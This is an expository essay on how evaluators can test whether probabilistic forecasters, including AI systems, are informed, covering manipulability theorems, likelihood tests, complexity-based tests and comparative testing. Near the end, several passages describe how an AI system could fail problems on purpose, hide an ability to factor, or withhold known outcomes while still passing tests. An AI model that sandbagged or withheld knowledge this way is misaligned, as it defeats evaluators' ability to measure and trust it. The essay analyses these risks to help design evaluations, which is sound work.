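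The number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of periods. For 20 periods with two outcomes each, a complete theory contains 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 forecasts. At a tenth of a cent each, these would cost about $1,000 in total, but the forecasts for 40 periods would cost about $1 billion.

Random sampling would reveal common problems. If one history in 1,000 produced a suspicious answer, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one such history about 95% of the time. But the same sample would have only a 0.3% chance of including the history with 20 dry days, which the global category test might need. That test uses the model's forecasts only along listed sequences that match the real weather up to some day, so it doesn't require all million forecasts. But it needs the forecasts to continue forever along each of those sequences, and collecting them would take infinitely many questions.

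Any finite test that passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities is manipulable, including a 20-day test that collects all 1,048,575 conditional forecasts. Freezing the model doesn't change this, because the forecaster in the theorem also picks its theory at random before the first outcome. A developer could make the same random choice when setting the weights or the prompt.

The extra answers are more useful for checking whether a model's forecasts are consistent. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance of rain tomorrow. For the day after, it gives 70% if tomorrow is rainy and 20% if tomorrow is dry. These answers imply a 40% chance of rain on the day after tomorrow (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2). If the model gives 55% when asked about that day directly, its answers can't all come from one theory.

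Paleka and colleagues ran checks of this kind on language models from 2024. For some checks on conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and forecasting accuracy was above 0.9. But when they adjusted a model's answers for consistency, its forecasts didn't become more accurate, and its results didn't improve on checks left out of the adjustment. Consistency is also easy to fake, since a model that gives rain a 50% chance after every history is perfectly consistent. And no outcome can contradict a forecast for a history that doesn't occur, so if a model knows the odds and misstates those forecasts, the outcomes can't show it.

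The model also has to treat an invented history as real. Its training data may contradict that history, or the model may detect the test and answer differently. Some histories are hard to invent convincingly. A wet week takes only seven daily outcomes to describe, but a successful drug trial would normally come with published results, share-price movements and reactions from doctors. To avoid far-fetched combinations, Paleka and colleagues had a language model score how relevant the two questions in each pair were to each other, and kept the highest-scoring pairs. Someone testing complete theories can't discard histories so freely, because the test may depend on an improbable one.

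A tester can check the model's answers on the one history that comes true. Before the first day, she asks a frozen copy of the model what it would forecast after each possible history of the next three days. After the three days, she gives another copy the real record and the accompanying news, and asks for its forecast. If this differs from the earlier forecast for the same history, either the news contained relevant information that the invented history lacked, or the model didn't treat the invented history as real. She can separate these explanations by giving another copy the real outcomes without the news. If the forecasts agree, she still learns little about the model's answers for improbable histories, which will almost never come true.

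## Likelihood tests over a restricted class of processes

A tester can also escape the impossibility theorems by assuming something about the process. Suppose she is confident that the outcomes behave like flips of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. She can then reject every theory that doesn't describe such a coin. This defeats the forecaster's strategy in the minimax proof, which is to answer any lottery over processes by announcing their average, because an average of coins with different biases doesn't behave like a coin with a fixed bias. For example, an equal mixture of a 20% coin and an 80% coin gives the first flip a 50% chance of heads, but after one head the chance of another rises to 68%. A tester who accepts only fixed-bias coins will reject that theory.

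### Which classes are testable

Pomatto calls a class of processes *testable* if, for every error rate ε, there is a test that gives a verdict after a finite number of periods and meets two conditions. First, whichever process in the class generates the data, a forecaster who reports that process passes with probability at least 1 − ε. Second, however a forecaster randomizes over theories, there is a process in the class under which that forecaster passes with probability at most ε.

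Whether a class is testable depends on the *total variation distance* between processes, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two processes give to the same event:

‖P − Q‖ = the maximum of |P(E) − Q(E)| over all events E.

For a fair coin and a 60% coin, the distance is 0.1 over one flip and about 0.7 over 100 flips. Over infinitely many flips it is 1, because a long-run frequency of exactly 60% has probability one for the 60% coin and zero for the fair coin.

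Pomatto proves that a class is testable exactly when, for every ε, some weighted average Q of its members is at a distance of at least 1 − ε from every member. (The average may also include limits of members.)

The tester uses such an average, Q, as the benchmark in a likelihood test, and the forecaster passes if its theory P assigns the observed outcomes a higher likelihood than Q does. With enough data, and when the distance between P and Q is nearly 1, the records that favour P have a probability near 1 under P and near 0 under Q. An honest expert therefore almost always passes. If the outcomes came from Q, every theory in the class would almost certainly fail, and so would any lottery over theories. Because Q is an average of processes in the class, each lottery must also be likely to fail under at least one of those processes.

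The proof of the converse uses the minimax theorem. If a test defeats every lottery, there is a single average under which every theory in the class is likely to fail. Each theory is likely to pass when it is true, so the average must be far from all of them.

### A coin of unknown bias

Let the class contain every coin, from 0% heads to 100%. The forecaster announces one bias, θ, before the first flip. For the benchmark, the tester averages over all biases with equal weight. Under this benchmark, every number of heads from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). If k of the n flips come up heads, the forecaster passes when

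C(n, k) × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k) > 1/(n + 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of sequences with k heads. The left side is the probability that the announced coin gives exactly k heads.

With 100 flips, the threshold is 1/101, or 0.99%. A fair coin gives 40 heads with probability 1.08% and 39 heads with probability 0.71%, so a forecaster who announces that the coin is fair passes if there are between 40 and 60 heads. If the coin really is fair, this happens 96% of the time. For other biases, an honest expert passes at least about 95% of the time.

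Announcing a fair coin passes on 21 of the 101 possible counts, and no other announcement passes on more. All counts are equally likely under the benchmark, so any announcement, or any random choice among announcements, passes with probability at most 21/101, or about 21%. This is also the highest possible pass rate averaged over all biases, so for any strategy there is some bias at which the forecaster passes at most 21% of the time.

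| Flips | Heads that pass a "fair coin" | Honest expert's pass rate if the coin is fair | Limit on what an uninformed forecaster can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 to 60 | 96% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 460 to 540 | 99% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 4,853 to 5,147 | 99.7% | 3% |

An uninformed forecaster might fail the global category test only on sequences that hardly ever occur. It fails the likelihood test on average across the possible biases, so this test can deter a forecaster that doesn't focus on the worst case. Pomatto shows that for coins the test also works, given enough data, against a forecaster that considers only biases close to some reference value. A forecaster that knows the bias is between 45% and 55% can announce 50% and pass more than 90% of the time with 100 flips, averaged over that range. The average falls to about 30% with 10,000 flips and about 4% with a million.

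The test is less effective against a forecaster who knows the bias and misstates it slightly. If the coin is fair, a forecaster who announces 45% still passes 86% of the time with 100 flips. With 10,000 flips, that forecaster almost always fails, but one who announces 49% still passes about 83% of the time.

An honest forecaster that doesn't know the bias does worse than this liar. If it thinks all biases equally likely, its honest forecast after k heads in t flips is (k + 1)/(t + 2), which changes as it learns. This forecasting rule is the benchmark theory, which lies outside the class, so the tester rejects it immediately. The test favors forecasters that know the bias in advance, so an AI system that truthfully expresses its uncertainty fails.

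### The least manipulable test

Pomatto proves that, among tests with the same number of observations and the same pass rate for honest experts, the best likelihood test gives an uninformed forecaster the lowest guaranteed chance of passing. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses.

1. Fix a benchmark Q and a theory P, and suppose honest experts must pass 95% of the time. By the lemma, among all rules that pass P at least 95% of the time when P is true, a likelihood comparison with a suitable threshold passes P least often when the outcomes come from Q.
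2. Find this minimum pass rate for every theory in the class and take the highest. However the tester designs her test, a forecaster who knows that the outcomes come from Q can do at least this well by choosing the right theory.
3. Choose the benchmark that makes this highest rate as low as possible. By the minimax theorem, an uninformed forecaster can guarantee itself that rate, or come as close as it likes, against any test that meets the tester's requirements. The likelihood test with this benchmark allows it no more.

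The best test can have different thresholds for different theories, and the tester may have to break ties at random. The coin test above uses a convenient benchmark and one threshold for all biases, so it may not be the best test.

If all theories face the same deadline, a likelihood test is prequential, because the product of the forecasts along the observed history is the probability of the whole record. Pomatto shows that any class testable by a fixed deadline can be tested with a likelihood test, with at most a slightly higher error rate.

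### Processes with memory

In a Markov process, the chance of rain depends only on the previous day's weather. A theory of this kind specifies the chance of rain on the first day, after a rainy day, and after a dry day. For the benchmark, the tester can draw the last two chances independently, with all values equally likely, and average over the resulting processes. Pomatto proves that this average is at distance 1 from every Markov process, so the class is testable.

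Suppose that rain follows 80 of 100 rainy days and 20 of 100 dry days, and that all the theories agree with the benchmark about the first day. A theory that puts the chance of rain at 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry day gives this record about 100 times the probability that the benchmark does, so it passes. A theory with 70% and 30% gives it about 0.6 times the benchmark's probability and narrowly fails. The forecaster who says 50% every day would pass the calibration test but fails this one by a factor of more than 10^14.

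A much larger class contains the *mixing* processes, in which every history is possible and what happens now has almost no bearing on the distant future. To test this class, the tester can average 20 coins with different biases, which is equivalent to picking one at random and flipping it forever. The long-run frequency of heads shows which coin she picked, so there are 20 possible long-run results, and the average gives each a probability of 1/20. A mixing process gives all its probability to just one of them, because it assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to any event that depends only on the distant future. The distance between the average and any mixing process is therefore at least 0.95, and more coins bring it closer to 1.

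For this class, however, the tester can't set the same deadline for every theory. A mixing process may follow almost any pattern for 1,000 days and then behave like a series of coin flips. If the test always ended on day 1,000, the restriction would exclude almost nothing, and the uninformed forecaster could manipulate the test again. Pomatto's test avoids this by giving each theory its own deadline, which the tester can work out in advance, though it may be very distant.

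### Classes that are not testable

A smaller class can be harder to test. If the tester knows that a coin's bias is either 40% or 60%, the forecaster can pick one of the two at random and be right half the time. Any average of the two coins is within 0.5 of one of them, so this class isn't testable, even though the class of all coins is.

Pomatto gives another example of a restriction that excludes too few theories. The chance of rain on the first day must be below 25% or above 75%, and everything afterwards is unrestricted. Any average of these processes is within about 0.25 of a permitted one, because the forecaster only has to change the first day's chance. If a finite test passes honest experts 95% of the time, an uninformed forecaster can therefore guarantee a pass rate of about 70%.

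A strategic forecaster can also pass when the class is built around a trusted model. Economists sometimes consider all processes close to a baseline model, as Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed for decision makers who don't fully trust their own model. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio of a process to the baseline when that process is true. If the divergence is at most 0.1 over the whole series, the total variation distance from the baseline is at most about 0.31. If honest experts pass 95% of the time, a forecaster that announces the baseline, without using a lottery, passes at least 64% of the time under every process in the class.

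At the other extreme, the tester can allow everything except theories close to one chosen theory. Olszewski and Sandroni found such a class that can be tested in bounded time, even though the tester could never work out the true process from the data. Pomatto shows that if she fixes an error rate and allows exactly the theories at nearly the maximum distance from her chosen one, adding any other theory would make the class untestable. An expert whose true theory is near the chosen one still fails.

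### Exchangeable processes

A process is *exchangeable* if the order of outcomes doesn't matter, so all sequences of the same length with the same number of rainy days are equally likely. De Finetti's theorem says that every such process is equivalent to choosing a coin's bias at random and then flipping that coin forever. The bias can be drawn from any distribution, so this class contains the averages that the class of coins left out. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that an uninformed forecaster can manipulate any finite test of a class that, like this one, contains all averages of its members and all limits of sequences of members.

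With unlimited data the result is different, even for a prequential test. Sandroni and Shmaya constructed one that runs as follows.

1. The infinite series of outcomes reveals the bias, which is the long-run frequency of rain.
2. The forecasts along that series reveal the lottery over biases that the forecaster's theory implies, since two different lotteries can't produce the same forecasts on every day of the series.
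3. The tester now has one announced lottery and one drawn bias. She applies a version of the global category test to them, with biases in the place of infinite histories.

An expert who knows the true lottery passes with probability 1. An uninformed forecaster, whatever its strategy, is certain to fail on a set of exchangeable processes that is topologically large but may have low probability.

After a million days, the tester can estimate the bias very accurately, but a finite test is still manipulable. Sandroni and Shmaya also point out that a forecaster may learn to predict well and still fail their test. If it starts by treating all biases as equally likely, its forecasts will end up arbitrarily close to the informed expert's, but it can't be sure of passing because it doesn't know how nature chose the bias. When the process is unrestricted, an uninformed forecaster can't learn to predict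 every process, but it can pass any prequential test that honest experts pass.

### Naming a date

*Testing theories with learnable and predictive representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a test in which the expert names a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. The tester waits until then and checks the prediction. An expert who knows the process passes, and an uninformed forecaster can't manipulate the test. The test is for a restricted class of processes, which covers those that statisticians normally use. A 2007 Technion talk abstract about an early version of the test lists exchangeable and Markov processes among them.

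This class is testable even though the exchangeable processes inside it are not testable on their own. If the process were certain to be exchangeable, an uninformed forecaster could name day 10,000, observe the frequency until then and predict that it would continue. But the larger class also contains processes that change later, such as one with a 20% chance of rain until day 10,000 and an 80% chance from then on. An expert who knows the process allows for the change, but an uninformed forecaster can't choose a date late enough for every process, even at random.

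An AI system could take this test without knowing the process exactly at the start, if it knew how long it would need to learn it. The evaluator would have to accept whatever date the system named, because setting her own limit would remove the protection that the open date provides.

### Testers with a prior

In Pomatto's approach, the tester starts with a class and derives the benchmark from it. A Bayesian tester starts with a prior, meaning her own probabilities for the possible processes, and accepts that honest experts may fail on processes she considers very unlikely. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2011, gives her a prequential test. She makes her own forecasts by updating the prior, and the expert passes if two things are true of the infinite record:

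- the likelihood of the expert's forecasts eventually stays above the likelihood of hers;
- the squared differences between the two sets of forecasts add up to infinity.

Without the second condition, a forecaster that knows her prior could depart from her forecasts until it was slightly ahead and then copy them forever. Under her prior, if it aimed to finish only 1% ahead, it could succeed with a probability of about 99%. The second condition requires it to keep disagreeing with her, and under her prior it then falls behind with probability 1.

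Honest experts fail only when the tester's own forecasts approach the truth so quickly that the squared differences have a finite sum, in which case she has little need of an expert. If she starts with a uniform prior over a coin's unknown bias θ, she learns the bias, but her average squared error after t flips is about θ(1 − θ)/t, and the sum of these errors is infinite. An expert who knows the bias therefore passes. However, the sum grows slowly, reaching only about 3.5 after a million flips of a fair coin, and the tester never gets a final verdict.

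Stewart also argues that testers have little reason to insist that every honest expert pass. If a tester changes her test to fail anyone who announces one particular theory, she loses only if she gives that theory a positive probability of being true. To object to every such change, she would need to take seriously a separate prior for every conceivable theory and judge each change by the prior under which it looks worst.

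Silva (2020), in *An informational Ponzi-scheme*, makes a broader objection, that the impossibility results are largely a consequence of refusing to use any prior. In Silva's example, an expert states the chance of rain tomorrow and passes if the more likely outcome occurs. If the true chance is 50%, an honest expert passes half the time, and so does an uninformed forecaster who picks a side by tossing a coin. Judged by the worst case, the test is useless. But if the tester thinks all chances from 0 to 100% are equally likely, she expects an honest expert to pass 75% of the time and an uninformed forecaster only 50%. If she began by giving each type even odds, a failure would raise the probability that the forecaster is uninformed to two thirds. (Silva gives three quarters, but Bayes' rule gives two thirds.)

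The objection is right that a test can be informative on average even if it fails in the worst case. But as Stewart notes, a tester with a fixed prior should still expect an uninformed forecaster to pass any test that every honest expert passes. For the test to be informative, the tester needs a prior and also has to let some honest experts fail, as Silva's test does when the true chance is close to 50%.

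The result then depends on how good the prior is. If the true chances in Silva's example are spread evenly between 45% and 55%, an honest expert passes only 52.5% of the time. Reliably distinguishing this expert from a coin tosser would take well over 1,000 questions, and a tester who expected a 75% pass rate would soon dismiss both.

### When an evaluator can defend the assumption

A tester who chooses the wrong class may reject honest experts and pass uninformed forecasters. Suppose she assumes that each day's rain is an independent flip of the same coin, but each day actually has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. She would reject an expert outright for saying 80% after rain and 20% after a dry day, because those forecasts vary. A forecaster who knows nothing and says 50% every day would pass the 100-day coin test about 70% of the time. The tester can reduce this risk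 by choosing a larger class, but that class may need far more data or be untestable.

An evaluator of an AI system is in the strongest position when she can create the process herself. Drawing coding problems at random from a large fixed pool and giving each to a fresh copy of the same model makes the results independent, with a constant success rate. She can then ask the system to announce that rate and run the coin test on its answer herself.

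She can better distinguish systems that know their success rates from those that don't, using the same number of problems, by dividing the problems into categories. Suppose she has ten categories of 100 problems, asks for a success rate in each category and requires the system to pass at least seven of the ten coin tests. A system that knows its rates passes more than 99% of the time. For any uninformed strategy, there is some combination of success rates for which it passes about 0.1% of the time, compared with the 8% limit for a single rate over 1,000 problems.

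These figures assume that the system knows nothing about the rates. If it knows that models like it usually solve 70% to 80% of such problems, it can announce 75% for every category and pass more than 90% of the time. It could also make a false rate accurate by failing some problems on purpose, so questions about outcomes that the system can't influence are safer.

Under Pomatto's result on mixing processes, questions about the outside world can have different chances of a yes and still form a testable class, provided the outcomes are independent and no chance is 0 or 1. The system commits to all its forecasts at once, and the evaluator compares them with the same uniform average over coins. With 1,000 questions, an honest expert passes at least about 91% of the time, and no uninformed strategy can guarantee more than about a 9% chance of passing. A system that knows the overall frequency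 of yes can still pass by giving that frequency as every forecast. The evaluator could guard against this by adding Stewart's second condition, which fails any system whose forecasts stay too close to her own.

Independence is hard to defend for geopolitical questions, because a single war or change of government can settle dozens of them at once. If the evaluator allows for every possible connection between the questions, the class is no longer restricted. Many scientific questions are one-offs, such as whether a particular drug will work or whether someone will prove a particular conjecture within a year. An evaluator can group them with earlier questions that look similar, but she can't use the outcomes to check her choice of group, and a knowledgeable system may have good reason to think the new question differs from the earlier ones.

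## Tests that exploit limited computing power

The impossibility theorems show that a passing strategy exists, but the forecaster still has to compute each forecast before it is due. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes three tests that exploit the forecaster's limited computing power. Each test passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, ends after a fixed number of days and uses only the forecasts made. By Sandroni's theorem, some randomized strategy therefore defeats each test, but carrying out that strategy takes a lot of computing.

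### Running the forecaster in advance

For the first test, the tester runs the forecaster's own program. Suppose the program gives rain a 50% chance on the first day, and after that gives each day an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. The tester starts with rain and then chooses the less likely outcome each day, which produces rain, dry, rain, dry, rain. The program gives this record a probability of 0.5 × 0.2⁴, or 0.08%.

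The tester then fails a forecaster only if this exact record occurs and the forecaster gave it a probability below 5%. An honest expert therefore fails less than 5% of the time, while the program is certain to fail if the weather follows the record. Five days are enough against any deterministic program, because each day's choice at least halves the record's probability, leaving it at no more than 1/32, or about 3%.

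This test takes as long as the forecaster's program, multiplied by a polynomial in the number of days (roughly, the number of days raised to a fixed power). Fortnow and Vohra also construct a single sequence of weather that defeats every program that runs within a given time limit. The tester lists the programs and chooses each day's outcome to counter one of them, in this order: program 1, then 1 and 2, then 1, 2 and 3, and so on. Program 100 is targeted for the fifth time on day 5,456.

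In *Expressible inspections*, Hu and Shmaya (2013) drop the time limit and construct a test that no computer program, however slow, can manipulate. The test has no deadline but can fail a forecaster on any day. The tester again lists all programs, starting from number 0, and looks for an unlucky record for each. If honest experts may fail at most 5% of the time, program m gets a record of m + 11 days and a share of the allowed error equal to 5%/2^(m+1), so that the shares add up to 5%. Some programs run forever without producing a forecast, and no algorithm can identify all of them (the *halting problem*). The tester therefore gives every program more and more time, and adds each unlucky record to the test when she finds it.

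Hu and Shmaya also prove that a forecaster that could solve the halting problem could manipulate any test that a computer can carry out. It would need this power because its first forecast has to leave it a way to avoid failing on any later day. If the test has a deadline, an ordinary program can find a passing strategy by searching through all strategies that use a fine enough grid of probabilities, so the only computational obstacle is the time the search takes.

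These tests have little practical use. Program number 1,000,000 in Hu and Shmaya's list needs an unlucky record more than a million days long, and an AI system would come far later in the list. Each program is also certain to do badly only on its own unlucky record, which real weather will almost never produce.

### The factoring test

In Fortnow and Vohra's second test, the tester reads the outcomes as a number followed by its prime factors, largest first, and fails a forecaster who gave the correct factors too little probability. She doesn't need to run the forecaster to do this.

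For example, 8,051 (97 × 83) can be written in binary as a sequence of days, with a rainy day for each 1 and a dry day for each 0. The sequence below leaves out some bookkeeping in the original encoding.

| Days | Weather | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | 1111101110011 | 8,051 |
| 14 to 20 | 1100001 | 97 |
| 21 to 27 | 1010011 | 83 |

After day 27, the tester multiplies 97 by 83 to check the factors. She then multiplies the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the actual weather on days 14 to 27. The forecaster fails if the product is below 5%. If the weather doesn't spell a number and its correct factors, every forecaster passes.

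| Forecaster | Probability given to each day's actual weather | Probability given to the factors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the factors will appear and says so | 100% | 100% | Pass |
| Knows the factors will appear but understates it | 81% | 5.2% | Pass |
| Can't factor | 50% | 0.006% | Fail |

To see why an honest expert rarely fails, let q be the true chance that the correct factors follow once the first 13 days have spelled 8,051. An honest expert's forecasts for the 14 days multiply to exactly q. If q is at least 5%, the expert passes. If q is below 5%, the expert fails only when the factors appear, which happens with probability q. The same is true of every other number, so if p_m is the chance that the weather begins by spelling the number m, and q_m is the chance that its factors follow, the expert's total chance of failing is

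Σ p_m × q_m, summed over the numbers with q_m below 5%,

which is less than 5%.

An uninformed forecaster that passes on every sequence must be able to factor. To factor 8,051, anyone could show it the first 13 days, which encode the number, then draw the weather for day 14 at random using the odds it states, show it the result, and repeat through day 27. On average, at least one run in 20 would produce the correct factors, so 60 runs would find them about 95% of the time. Multiplying the two numbers from each run would show whether they were correct.

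Factoring 8,051 is easy, but the tester can use numbers with hundreds of digits. Her computer could still multiply the factors in a fraction of a second.

A forecaster that can factor can pass this test without knowing anything about the process. Whenever the record begins with a number, it can compute the factors and predict them with certainty. It passes if they appear, and every forecaster passes if anything else happens. The test therefore measures whether the forecaster can factor (or already knows the factors), and provides little evidence about whether its forecasts are informed or honest.

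### How hard factoring is in December 2026

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers. Shor's algorithm would factor large numbers in polynomial time, but it requires a quantum computer that nobody has yet built (Newsroom America, *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears*, 2026).

The best published method for ordinary computers is the number field sieve, whose running time grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits. In November 2026, Google Research published AI-generated papers that establish its running time without unproven assumptions. They don't make it faster, according to a Ledger executive quoted in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026). (RSA is a widely used encryption system that depends on the difficulty of factoring.)

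In September, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) explains why the 617-digit RSA-2048 remains out of reach for ordinary computers. Two months later, Google DeepMind's AI agents found cheaper ways to attack 1,024-bit RSA keys, but keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

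On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that RSA is unaffected. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already rejected rumors of a practical polynomial-time factoring method.

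A test with 617-digit numbers would therefore defeat every publicly known method. But an outside evaluator can't be sure what an unreleased model can do, and its developer might keep a faster method secret. Switching to another hard problem may not remove this doubt. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic has also found weaknesses in the mathematics behind two encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, though not enough to break them in practice.

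### Outcomes that record a proof

The third test uses PSPACE-hard problems, which are probably much harder than factoring. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. A problem is PSPACE-hard if an efficient method for solving it could be used to solve every problem in PSPACE efficiently. One example is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, if the board can be any size. Computer scientists don't expect even quantum computers to solve such problems efficiently.

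The tester can't easily check a bare claim that the first player wins. But in an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a much weaker verifier by answering a series of random questions. If the claim is false, the prover will almost certainly get caught. Fortnow and Vohra's tester reads the outcomes as a transcript of such a proof, with a claim followed by the prover's messages and the verifier's questions in turn. She fails the forecaster if all of these are true:

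- the transcript would convince the verifier;
- the forecaster gave each of the verifier's questions a probability of at most 1/√q, where q is the number of possible questions;
- the forecaster gave the prover's messages a combined probability of at most 1/n, where n is the length of the claim.

An honest expert rarely fails because almost every series of questions has only one set of messages that would convince the verifier. If the expert assigns those messages a probability of at most 1/n, they appear at most that often. A few bad questions would let other messages succeed, but the second condition makes these questions rare whenever the expert could fail. Suppose n is 100, there are 10³⁰ possible questions, and each of 100 rounds has at most 100 bad ones. The bad questions then add at most 100 × 100/10¹⁵, or 10⁻¹¹, to the expert's 1% chance of failing.

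If a forecaster passes whatever happens, messages drawn using the forecaster's stated odds can replace the prover's. The verifier then accepts a true claim about once in every n attempts, but almost never accepts a false one. Repeating this enough times shows whether the claim is true, so the forecaster must be able to solve PSPACE-hard problems.

### When nature is easy to compute

Fortnow and Vohra acknowledge that their proofs allow nature to be very complicated. They also give a simpler process, in which nature picks two large primes at random and the outcomes spell out their product, followed by the primes. This process is easy to run, but a forecaster who passes the factoring test on it can factor typical products of large primes, which would break many encryption systems.

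An honest AI system can also fail on this process, despite the test's promise to pass honest experts. Suppose the system knows exactly how nature picks the primes, but not which ones it picked. Once the product has appeared, the true chance of each remaining outcome is either 0% or 100%, and the system can't find out which without factoring the product. If it honestly says 50%, it fails. The guarantee of "passing the truth" therefore protects only forecasters who can compute the true chances, which may take more than knowing how the process works. Hu and Shmaya explicitly assume that the honest expert has no computational limits, even though the uninformed forecaster does.

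Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, treat forecast tests like interactive proofs. They call a test *complete* if a forecaster who knows nature's probabilities passes with high probability, and *sound* if an uninformed forecaster has only a small chance of passing. They prove an incompleteness theorem for a nature that runs in polynomial time: for every complete polynomial-time test, some uninformed polynomial-time forecaster passes with high probability.

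This seems to conflict with the example of the two primes, because a computer can also run that process in polynomial time. The difference is that the primes are a secret, chosen before the first outcome. If the theorem covered both this process and the factoring test, an efficient forecaster could factor large numbers. So unless factoring is easy, either the theorem doesn't cover processes with such secrets, or the factoring test doesn't count as complete because an efficient expert without the secret would fail it.

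The theorem means an evaluator can't rely on a test just because it looks complicated. If an efficient algorithm can calculate each day's chances from the public record, a forecaster with somewhat more computing power than the tester may be able to pass it without knowing that algorithm in advance.

### Building a forecaster that passes

Computer scientists have also approached the problem from the other side, by fixing a family of tests and building a forecaster that passes all of them. Dwork and colleagues call a forecaster *outcome indistinguishable* if no test in the family can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the forecaster's own probabilities. In symbols, for every test A in the family,

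|P(A accepts a real outcome) − P(A accepts a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε.

Suppose a program predicts whether patients will survive, and a test accepts a record if the patient is over 70 and survived. If 20% of patients are over 70 and 60% of those survive, the test accepts 12% of real records. If the program gives patients over 70 an average survival chance of 45%, the test accepts 9% of simulated records. The difference is 3 percentage points, so the program fails if ε is 1%.

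The builder can repair the program without understanding why those patients survive. She raises its predictions for everyone over 70 by one percentage point and runs all the tests again. The procedure is:

1. Start by predicting 50% for everyone.
2. Look for a test in the family whose two acceptance rates differ by more than ε.
3. Move the predictions by ε in the direction that narrows the difference, for the patients whose acceptance depends on the outcome.
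4. Repeat until every test passes.

The procedure always ends because each repair brings the predictions closer to the true chances. The average squared distance between the two is at most 0.25 at the start and falls by at least ε² with each repair, so there can be at most 0.25/ε² repairs. That is 25 repairs if ε is 10% and 2,500 if ε is 1%. Each repair adds a copy of one test to the program. If every test is a circuit of size at most s, the finished program has a size of order s/ε², however complicated the true process is.

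The forecaster therefore needs to be larger than each test, but not larger than the whole family. With a bigger family, finding the tests it fails takes longer and requires more data, but the limit on the number of repairs stays the same. This forecaster learns from real outcomes, unlike the uninformed one in Sandroni's theorem. Its guarantee covers new patients from the same population, not every possible sequence of outcomes.

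If the tests can also see the program's prediction for each patient, passing them is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which means calibration within every chosen group. Each test corresponds to particular groups of patients, such as those over 70 who received a 45% prediction. If the tests can't see the predictions, the program can pass by meeting a weaker condition, that its average prediction in each group matches the group's average outcome.

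Passing takes much more computation if a test can query the program about other patients. Each repair then has to include a copy of the existing program for every query in the test. With two queries per test, the number of copies roughly doubles with each repair, so 25 repairs could produce about 2²⁵, or 34 million, copies. If the tests have access to the program's code, Dwork and colleagues' bound grows even faster.

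Much of this computation may be unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues build a chain of tests that use the program's answers on easier problems to check harder ones. For example, the total number of solutions to a puzzle is the number with the first square white plus the number with it black. A tester can count the solutions to tiny puzzles herself, then use the program's answers about smaller puzzles to check the outcomes for larger ones. To pass every test in the chain, the program has to solve problems far beyond the tester's ability. The proof that this requires a lot of computation relies on an unproven but plausible assumption about how hard it is to count certain patterns in networks.

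### When the AI system is the stronger party

Computational limits protect a tester if she can outcompute the forecaster, or if the forecasts are about answers that are easy to check but hard to find. An evaluator often can't outcompute a powerful AI system, because running it in advance takes at least as much computing as the system uses, and she may not have access to a copy. If she can run a copy, she can find a sequence of outcomes to which it gives a low probability, but she can't make elections or drug trials turn out that way. She could instead select questions whose correct answers the system considers unlikely, but that would be unfair to an honest system that didn't know how she had selected them.

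Even a much weaker evaluator can use the second advantage. She can pick two large primes, reveal their product, ask the system to forecast the primes' digits, and check the answer immediately. If the system gives the correct digits a high probability, it has either obtained the primes or can factor their product. But a system that can factor might hide this by saying 50% for every digit. An honest system that can't factor would fail the test in the same way, so a failure doesn't show which kind of system she has.

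A system with more computing power than its tester can also withhold what it knows and still pass. Dwork and colleagues describe a world in which half the individuals are certain to have one outcome and half are certain to have the other, but no efficient observer can tell the groups apart. A forecast of 50% for everyone then passes every efficient test. An AI system with enough computing power to separate the groups could know every outcome in advance and still say 50% each time, and a tester limited to efficient tests could not detect the withholding from the forecasts and outcomes.

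Most questions that evaluators want to ask don't contain a hidden factoring problem. For instance, the two-neighbor rule defeats a calibration test on election forecasts with almost no computation. The hardness results show that some tests take a great deal of computation to defeat, so an evaluator who relies on computational limits has to show that her own test is one of them.

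## Tests that compare forecasters

A tester who can't restrict the process or outcompute the forecaster may still find a second forecaster. She then only has to decide which of the two is better informed, and that is easier than deciding whether either is informed at all.

Suppose that each morning nature tosses a fair coin to set that day's chance of rain at either 80% or 20%. A forecaster who never sees the coin can say 50% every day. The weather behaves exactly as if that were the chance, so any test of a single forecaster that passes the truth must also pass this forecaster, as in the minimax proof. But a rival who sees the coin can say 80% or 20% on the right days, and the first forecaster then looks worse. As Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), the impossibility result fails once somebody knows which process nature drew.

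### Comparing likelihoods

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test multiplies together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to the actual outcomes, and selects the forecaster with the larger product. The rival's forecasts serve the same purpose as the artificial benchmark in Pomatto's likelihood tests. In the example, the ratio of the informed forecaster's product to its rival's is multiplied by 1.6 on days when the likelier weather occurs and by 0.4 on other days. The informed forecaster has a 91% chance of being ahead after 20 days and a more than 99.9% chance after 100.

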